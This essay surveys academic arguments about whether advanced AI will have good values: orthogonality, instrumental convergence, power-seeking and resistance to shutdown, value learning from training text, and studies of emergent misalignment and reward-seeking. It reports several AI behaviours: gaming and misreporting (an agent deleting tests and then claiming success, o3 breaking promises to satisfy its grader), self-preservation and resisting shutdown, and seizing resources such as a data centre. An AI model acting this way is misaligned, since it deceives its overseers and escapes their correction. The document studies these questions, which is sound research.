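Salib and Goldstein cite two examples as evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded now have less conflict, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both examples involve people, and neither side could copy itself or do all of the other's work.

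The stronger side can also secure peace by giving up very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each side more than 40%. If the machine instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from war and people only 4%. Both would then prefer even a settlement that left people with 5%.

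### Wages when machines are better at everything

This trade requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could repair its own servers better than any person, but it couldn't use the same computing power to steer repair robots and find primes. It would do better to give people vaccine formulas in exchange for the repairs.

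For example, suppose an hour of a machine's computing time can produce $1,000 worth of research or carry out 10 repairs. Each repair costs the machine $100 in lost research. A person can do two repairs an hour or earn $10 an hour elsewhere, so each repair costs the person $5 in lost wages. Any price between $5 and $100 a repair leaves both better off. At $40, the person earns $80 an hour and the machine saves $60 per repair, even though the machine does repairs five times faster.

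Now suppose the machine learns to do 1,000 repairs an hour, while other machines take over so much work that the person can earn only $1 an hour elsewhere. A repair now costs the machine $1 and the person 50 cents. The person still has the comparative advantage, and any price in between still benefits both. But even at $1 a repair, ten hours of work brings in only $20. If food and shelter cost $30 a day, the person can't live on that. People with savings or land could make up the difference, as long as the machines respected their property.

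Salib and Goldstein see a related danger if energy limits the machine. People need energy to live, so a machine that used it more efficiently would gain by seizing the supply and letting humans "starve in the dark". If the machine is short of chips instead, it can trade with people by offering food and power that it doesn't much need. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable machine might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, in which case greater ability would make people safer. But they accept that trade stops protecting anyone once a machine can win without losing anything or has no limits on what it can do. They write that "we are dead either way" if a machine is already that powerful when people consider giving it rights.

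Salib and Goldstein would therefore refuse AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves, and would let them own property only if they made disclosures to regulators. They also suggest a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, so that a machine would always lose something by attacking people. Even so, people who expect a machine to grow stronger have a reason to attack while they can still win, and the machine has a reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein hope to avoid this by granting the rights early, to systems too weak to threaten anyone. They think machines would believe the offer because people would be paying for work that they could have had for nothing.

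## The case that capability does not settle values

Trade and mutual need can restrain a machine without changing its goals. The people most worried about AI doubt that greater ability would change those goals either, even if the machine understood ethics. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) allowed that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass people at it, but he held that its original motives would be up to its designers. They could make a machine that served humanity or one particular person and had no wish to rebel, or one that wanted only paperclips and "would resist with all its might" any attempt to change that.

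A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could write a better essay than any human on why paperclips don't matter, if selling the essay would pay for more wire. Bostrom was thinking of designers who specify a goal. Today's developers train a network and may not know what goals, if any, the training has given it, so saying that a machine's goals are "up to the designers" now overstates their control. But that loss of control is no reason to expect the machine's goals to be good.

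### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis and stated it precisely, describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, more or less every point would represent a possible agent.

The phrase "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A goal must also connect to the agent's decision-making, which takes processing power. And a highly intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are logically possible. He adds that a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, but that is a guess about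 engineering and doesn't follow from the thesis.

The idea goes back to David Hume, who separated belief from desire in 1739. He argued that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still have no motivation to act on them.

Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A machine's other desires might outweigh the pull of its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Or it might be so unlike a human mind that nothing in it counts as a belief or a desire. Müller and Cannon's objection to arbitrary limits on what a machine can think applies to the second possibility. The first is easier to accept, since even moral internalism implies only that moral beliefs bring some motive to do what is right. The cyberneticist Francis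 Heylighen rejects the thesis, while Dung defends it against the argument from moral truth.

Someone might object that a really intelligent machine would consider everyone its plans affected, because those people could affect its plans. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, replies that pursuing a goal well is different from asking whether to pursue it, and calls the second ability wisdom. In one of Chang's examples, a programming agent told to clean up a project's files deletes the tests that would have revealed faults, then reports success. The example is ambiguous, because a more intelligent agent might have understood what its user wanted. Chang also relies on Bostrom's thesis to separate wisdom from intelligence, so the argument gives the thesis no independent support.

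### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He argues for the remaining goals in three stages.

He begins with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that is better than any other at collecting whatever reward it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks there is a goal that no intelligent machine could pursue must say that AIXI would fail to design one that does, and that a rich human society would also fail after trying for a million years.

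If engineers can build machines about as capable as people, Armstrong thinks they could give those machines any goal that some person has had, and people have included "religious saints, serial killers, instinctive accountants". For stranger goals, he suggests joining two programs. One does the thinking and has the overriding goal of continuing to run. The other measures progress towards the chosen goal and threatens to erase the first if there isn't enough. The second program can be quite stupid, just as a robber with a gun can make a locksmith open a safe without knowing how safes work.

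For superhuman machines, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that answers questions accurately, connected to a human-level machine that has some goal. The machine asks the Oracle what would follow from each action it could take, then chooses the action that best serves its goal. Together the two make a superintelligent agent with that goal. An optimist who objects that the Oracle would lie once it saw what its answers were for is assuming that the Oracle already cares about the consequences.

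Armstrong also argues that if builders had an immoral goal and expected intelligent machines to become moral, they would do everything they could to prevent it. And if their machines ended up with goals they hadn't intended, he sees no reason why the mistakes should all lead to the same goals.

These arguments make a strong case that highly intelligent machines with bad goals are possible, but they don't show how likely such machines are. That depends on who builds them and for what purpose. Armstrong accepts that he hasn't proved the thesis for machines that people could build, and that real developers will aim at a narrow range of goals. He offers the thesis mainly as a warning that developers can't count on intelligence to produce good goals. If he is right, a superintelligence needn't be good, but the ones that companies build might still usually turn out well.

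### Why a machine would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that a machine with a bad goal would normally have a reason to keep it. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could choose to care about people instead. It expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it changes. It judges the change by its current goal, so it has a strong reason to keep that goal. Even if it can predict that people would call the new goal better, it chooses the option that it expects to produce more paperclips.

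Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and if the reward is flawed, the agent can earn it without doing what its designers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a 2017 experiment in which Jan Leike and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. The agent learned to stop watering and put a bucket over its head, so that it saw no dry tomatoes. A cleverer agent with the same reward might find the bucket sooner, and would have no reason to take it off. But this agent knew nothing about gardening, so the experiment doesn't show what a system that understood the gardener's purpose would do.

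Bostrom lists several exceptions to goal preservation. If others can inspect a machine's goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless it values keeping promises as an end in itself. The machine would then have a reason to adopt that value, which would support Salib and Goldstein's case for trade. A machine might also want to become compassionate, or discard part of a goal that takes too much space to store. People also sometimes choose to change what they value, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to love it later.

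Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the means required by a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail. They may be right, but this offers little protection from a machine that compares possible futures and chooses the one with the most paperclips, because that will usually be a future in which it still aims to make them. A machine that doesn't plan this way might drift towards better goals or worse ones.

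### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are useful for many goals, so Bostrom expects intelligent agents with very different final goals to seek them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine calculating pi might have nothing against people but could still have a reason to act against them, because they might switch it off and they use energy and materials that could go into more computers for finding digits.

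Even a modest goal might not limit a machine's use of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as each check made success slightly more certain and had no downside for that goal. He accepts that a machine might not seek more resources if they were hard to get or if equally powerful rivals already held them.

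Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly suggested that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build computers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over the planet, but Minsky was worried about a machine that could.

### Is power useful, or will machines seek it?

Thorstad argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that machines will cause a catastrophe, someone must show that they would seek power, and so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control.

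In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests whether rationality alone would make a machine seek resources or survival. He imagines Sia, a perfectly rational superintelligence with random desires. In a single choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one gives her vast resources and the other destroys her.

With more options, Sia shows some biases. She favours predictable results. In one of Gallow's illustrations, she chooses the most predictable of three options about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep them and choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose A. She could then keep her desires and get A, keep them and get B, or change them and get A. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three.

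For the same reason, she favours choices that lead to further choices. If she can take only one of ten prizes, and a different one is offered each day, she takes the first only if it is her favourite. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she passes up the first one 90% of the time.

This isn't a bias towards staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because playing can lead to many more choices. Gallow said in an online discussion that more of Sia's possible plans would involve seeking power, but that those plans would also be less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

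Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much she likes another. She might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. But someone who wants paperclips, or cures for diseases, usually wants more of them in a wide range of circumstances, and resources usually help. So instrumental convergence may hold for familiar kinds of goals even if it doesn't follow from rationality alone. Gallow advises finding out what desires real AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

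### When power is worth a risk

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim about power against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a situation where it can do everything it could do in the alternative, and more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

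If a situation expands all of an agent's abilities, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of achieving its goal now, and would have a 90% chance if it controlled a large data centre. If a failed attempt to seize the data centre would leave the machine no chance, trying is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is below one third, since two thirds of 90% is 60%.

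In real choices, one option rarely includes everything the other offers. Seizing a data centre, for example, might rule out every future in which its owners still trusted the machine. Tarsney accepts that in such cases we may need to know the machine's goals to predict what it will do. He thinks prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would rule out very little. The argument therefore applies better to a superintelligence that could take over than to a weaker system choosing between limited advantages.

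### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 with a theorem based on counting preferences. In a simplified version, a machine can settle permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we rank the five states in every possible order, being switched off comes first in only one fifth of the rankings, so most preferences would lead the machine to avoid shutdown.

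In reply, Thorstad replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the machine can only do something like count sheep. With 100 such states and the four original alternatives, about 96% of the ways to shuffle the machine's preferences would send it to Dreamland. So either we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting preferences doesn't predict behaviour and the original count gives little reason to expect machines to resist shutdown. Thorstad adds that a machine couldn't easily have ended up with any of the shuffled preferences. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and he doubts that a slightly different upbringing would have reversed this.

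He expects the same of AI systems trained on a wide range of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan. But Bostrom had already granted in 2003 that a machine might understand ethics, and post-training rewards answers like this one whatever the model's motives.

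Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we can't say whether acquiring vast resources promotes a goal until we name the alternative. On the obvious reading, resources promote a goal if they make success more likely than the alternative would. Suppose a machine's goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible. Buying a dairy farm may be better than doing nothing, but it is worse than going to the shop.

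That is a good objection to the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire vast resources. But it doesn't rule out the danger, because a machine can compare its options and choose the best one without a general theory of promotion. If its goal were to get the milk, it would go to the shop, but if its goal were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, acquiring more resources might well be its best option.

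### What Yudkowsky and Soares add

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. This doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence alone. They also need the following premises:

1. Because training rewards results and not motives, a superintelligence would probably end up with goals that nobody intended.
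2. Very few of those goals would be best served by keeping people alive, free and well.
3. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human survival would be able to defeat humanity.
4. People would not get a second chance, and experience with weaker systems would not prepare them well enough for the first.

They support the first premise by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. So a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that wants something else.

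But unintended goals may be harmless. Thorstad points out that a machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly more than its designers intended wouldn't threaten anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the differences between intended and actual goals to be large, or to become large as the machine gains power. The sweetener example offers some support for this, since people couldn't separate sweetness from energy so thoroughly before modern chemistry. But people who drink diet cola still eat. If training had given a machine a similarly lasting concern for people, greater power might change how it helped them without making it willing to kill them.

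## The case that machines take their values from human text and training

If a language model had a lasting concern for people, the obvious sources would be the text it learns from and the rewards its developers use. Some writers therefore think that intelligence neither produces good values nor prevents them. On their view, a model trained on human writing picks up human attitudes, and changing the writing or the rewards changes those attitudes. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing how the copies behave.

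### Why living things have goals

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) traces all values to the distinction between what helps an organism survive and what threatens it. A living thing survives only by continually rebuilding itself from food, water and energy. Natural selection removed the creatures that did this badly, and the rest passed on mechanisms that steer their descendants towards what keeps them alive. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, and a bacterium changes direction when the food around it thins out. Heylighen thinks that competition for scarce resources also gave animals their pecking orders and people their desire for power.

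A language model has no such process to protect. If the electricity fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. Its goals come from whoever types the request. People keep the models they find useful, so selection favours models that please people over models that would defeat them. Heylighen worries more about AI flattering people than conquering them, because chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions and suicidal thoughts.

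Heylighen argues that a model learns values together with knowledge. People who write for the public mostly condemn murder and theft, so a network that predicts their writing learns what they find acceptable as well as what they think true. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". If asked to maximize paperclip production, it will look for machinery and cheap materials. He thinks it would never suggest using human flesh, even if it had the necessary knowledge, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

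His last argument is meant to cover any intelligence, and goes roughly like this:

1. A real situation offers far more possible courses of action than any computer could examine.
2. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly all of them and attend to the few that matter.
3. It needs values to tell which ones matter.
4. So an intelligence stripped of values could not cope with the real world, and the orthogonality thesis does not apply to any intelligence that could.

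The first premise is hard to dispute. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could unfold in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Heylighen imagines a paperclip machine that tries to remove every obstacle in its way. It would have to deal with rust, termites, sunspots and every living person, and the remedies would interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for example, would stop termites but allow rust.

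The third premise is weaker, because "values" can mean either a sense of what is relevant to a goal or concern for other people. A chess program needs some way to tell a promising position from a hopeless one. The best programs do this well enough to beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ games, and they do it without any concern for people. A burglar walking down a street also notices what is relevant to his goal, such as an open window. So Heylighen shows that an intelligent agent must be able to judge what is relevant to its goal, but not that it must care about anyone. A dangerous machine might only need to notice the person about to switch it off, and it would not need a list of every other obstacle.

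His point about text still holds despite this objection. Today's models learned both their knowledge and their picture of human morals from the same text, which makes a blunder like the paperclip machine's less likely. But that text also includes confidence tricks, revenge tragedies and histories of how dictators took power, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too. Developers also reward models for results, which can teach them things that no author wrote down.

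Heylighen makes one exception to his reassurance, for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour the agents that spread best, whether or not they were useful. They might then compete with people for electricity, so he advises against giving agents the power to replicate.

### Machines as children

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's research arm X, gave a more popular version of the view in his 2021 book *Scary Smart*. He compares AI systems to children, who learn more from how adults behave than from what adults tell them. His example is Superman, who might have become a villain if a different couple had raised him. Gawdat therefore asks people to treat one another well, especially online, where the machines learn.

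In the book, he expected machines to overtake human intelligence by 2029 and to turn out well eventually. By August 2025 he was forecasting 12 to 15 years of dystopia, starting in 2027, before things improved. He blamed the bad years on people using AI for power and profit. His forecast about people became gloomier, but his theory of how machines get their values did not change, so a terrible 2030 would not disprove it.

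Good behaviour by the public would also not be enough to give machines good values, because developers choose which text to train them on. A company could give a rude forum little weight or leave it out. If Gawdat is right about how machines learn, the people who select the training data have far more influence than an ordinary person being polite.

### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects a language model. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable connections, which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most of the material about AI removed, along with stories about hostile non-human minds. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI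 systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved badly in the documents given to one version and well in those given to the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a bad one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' stated goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The bad options were tempting because they offered things like survival or resources. One set of scenarios resembled situations covered in the artificial documents. The other set came from textbooks, and none of the documents matched it.

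| What the model learned from | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and that effect carried over to the textbook scenarios. The model trained on ordinary text did only slightly better than random choice, which would pick the bad option 50% of the time. Human writing in general had not given it a firm character, at least for the role of an AI assistant.

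The effect also persisted after all four models had gone through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch to get most of this benefit. A post-trained model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time when the good documents were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Adding the documents lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

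In one result, however, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, developers would be wrong to remove every example of bad behaviour from the training data.

The experiment tested small models with multiple-choice questions, and choosing the good option on a test is easier than giving up a real advantage. The post-training also left out the reward-based training on mathematics and programming that leading companies use. The experiment varied stories about AI, not how people treat one another, so it supports Gawdat's general idea but doesn't test his advice.

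### When a narrow lesson spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues changed a finished model's conduct with a few thousand examples. In work published in *Nature* in January 2026, they trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes and not mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. When training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more generally, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

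Betley's team also ran a comparison in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not become harmful in general, so the bad code alone does not explain the effect. One explanation is that the model has learned from text which traits go together. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is more likely to be unpleasant in other ways than someone who supplies examples for a class. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

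Retraining can partly reverse the damage. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. They gave the models 320 provocative prompts and scored the worst of ten replies to each, from 0 for harmless to 1 for overtly harmful. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia answers, then fell to 0.43 after retraining on correct ones. With code, it rose to 0.39 and fell to 0.24. The largest model became the most harmful after the trivia training, at 0.80, but also recovered the most, falling to 0.18.

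Some models hardly change at all. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse. If a model behaved badly in a fraction *r* of its answers before the training and *r*′ afterwards, its score was

(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. The two newest models had the lowest scores. That might reflect progress, but the training method reached only some parts of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual network, which may explain why it barely changed. Each result comes from a single training run.

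Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training a model on false answers with no harmful content can do similar damage to training it on insecure code, if the model "disbelieves" the answers. They measured belief by, for example, the probability a model gives to the true answer when it has to choose between that and a false one. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. Among models trained on wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the worst, and the models lost little of their general ability.

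They also changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent events. One version of the training data came from a model told to assert a false outcome and never admit it was false. In the other version, the answers described a world in which that outcome was true and had consequences. Both versions taught the same falsehood, but the second harmed the trained model's behavior less for 11 of the 12 facts. The more a model still represented the truth internally while stating the falsehood, the worse it behaved, with one clear exception involving Pluto. Automatic content filters flagged at most 2.2% of this data, but at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

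This supports Heylighen's claim that knowledge and values are not separate in language models, since lessons about arithmetic changed how a model treated people. He finds that connection reassuring, but if it exists, a company updating a model's facts might damage its values without including any harmful sentences. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only one training method, on the Qwen and Gemma families, so nobody knows yet how often this happens in ordinary updates.

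### When a model learns to please its grader

Post-training also makes models less like the people whose writing they learned from. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments, then measured how much probability each model gave to what the person did. Models nearly always predicted people less well after post-training than before. The average gap was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Most of these experiments tested things like recognizing words or making choices, not ethics, and some of the lost resemblance is to human mistakes. But the more post-training shapes a model, the weaker an argument becomes if it relies on the model resembling the authors it read.

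Much of that work is reward training, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or it can learn to do what it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), an AI safety researcher, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A program playing a boat-racing game was reward hacking when it spun in circles to collect points, but it was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might consider faking a test result but do the work honestly because it thinks a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended.

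Following the developers and following the grader produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on artificial documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should favour finishing the task more than the second does, and if it follows its developers, the first copy should favour honesty more. The researchers did not put these statements in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

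They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reward-training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
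| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of these documents, so they did not create the dishonesty. They showed that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

A test with more trivial preferences gave a similar result. The documents described two parties' differing preferences about programming style, such as double or single quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on. When neither party was a grader, its choices changed much less. This makes it less likely that reward training simply made the model more responsive to any instruction.

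Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The problem also appears outside OpenAI. They cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check.

The effect does not always appear. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and found no such change. This was one person's course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of reward training has the effect it had in o3.

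Variety in training may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model of reward training to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts. If they all involve the same kind of puzzle, a trick that suits that puzzle gets reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they involve 100 different kinds, each trick gets reinforced about ten times, but "work out what the grader rewards" can be reinforced every time. In the toy model, reward-seeking can outcompete these tricks even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which should help researchers test arguments like this one.

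If variety does have this effect, developers face an awkward choice, because they also need variety to make a model generally capable. The optimistic version of the middle view would also be incomplete. A model's aims would still come from its training, as that view holds, but they might be aims that no one wrote about approvingly or meant to teach.

### Putting care in on purpose

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it. He admitted that he did not know how to build in such an instinct technically.

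Hinton wants machines to have a lasting concern of their own, which is what Heylighen says language models lack. This would be hard to produce, on Heylighen's account, because evolution developed parental care over millions of years, in creatures whose offspring died without it, and a training run contains nothing similar. A network could instead learn to imitate devoted mothers from descriptions of them. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some reason to think this would affect the network's choices, but no reason to think the imitation would last when the network could gain by dropping it. Mothers also favour their own children, so the instinct would have to extend to all of humanity to serve the common good.

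AI companies have written down how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's document mostly gives reasons rather than rules, and the company uses it to produce training material. This approach fits the experiments above fairly well. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and models that learned a falsehood as part of a coherent world behaved better than models that learned to assert it under orders. The second result concerned facts, though, and nobody has shown that it applies to moral principles.

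Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even where Claude's own ethical judgement might favour doing so, because training could have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. A reward-seeking model would complicate this plan, because it could learn the constitution thoroughly as a description of what the grader rewards and follow it only while it expected to be graded. Ordinary tests of good behaviour could not expose such a model. A developer could instead try the method Højmark's team used on o3, training a copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards breaking the constitution and checking whether the copy's behaviour changes.

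## The case that humans and machines are already one system

A developer who tests whether a model will follow its constitution treats the model as a separate party with its own motives. By contrast, some writers think that people and their machines already form a single system, so that asking what one will do to the other is like asking what a person's memory will do to the person. The idea is older than language models, and its defenders have meant very different things by it.

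### Fig trees and cyborgs

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovaries. Licklider had logged his own work and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He imagined a partnership in which computers would do that clerical work while people set the goals and judged the results.

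Licklider wrote that no such partnership existed yet, and he didn't expect it to last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. He also didn't consider every machine that needed people to be their partner. He refused to call some large automated systems of his day symbiotic, because their operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had been unable to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

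In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in 1985, Haraway (1991) claimed that humans and machines had already merged. "We are cyborgs," she wrote, meaning hybrids of machine and organism. She argued that the boundaries between humans and animals, between organisms and machines, and between physical and non-physical things had blurred. She called the cyborg an "ironic political myth" and used it to question fixed ideas of what is natural, including ideas about gender, not to report how much machinery people had in their bodies. She wrote that "who cyborgs will be is a radical question," and she did not think the merger made machines harmless. One of her examples was modern war, whose command and communication systems took $84 billion of the US defence budget in 1984.

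### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), made a more exact claim, known as the parity principle: if something in the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. If an implant in the player's brain turned the shape instead, most people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

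Clark and Chalmers then apply the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, even if everything inside his head had been the same.

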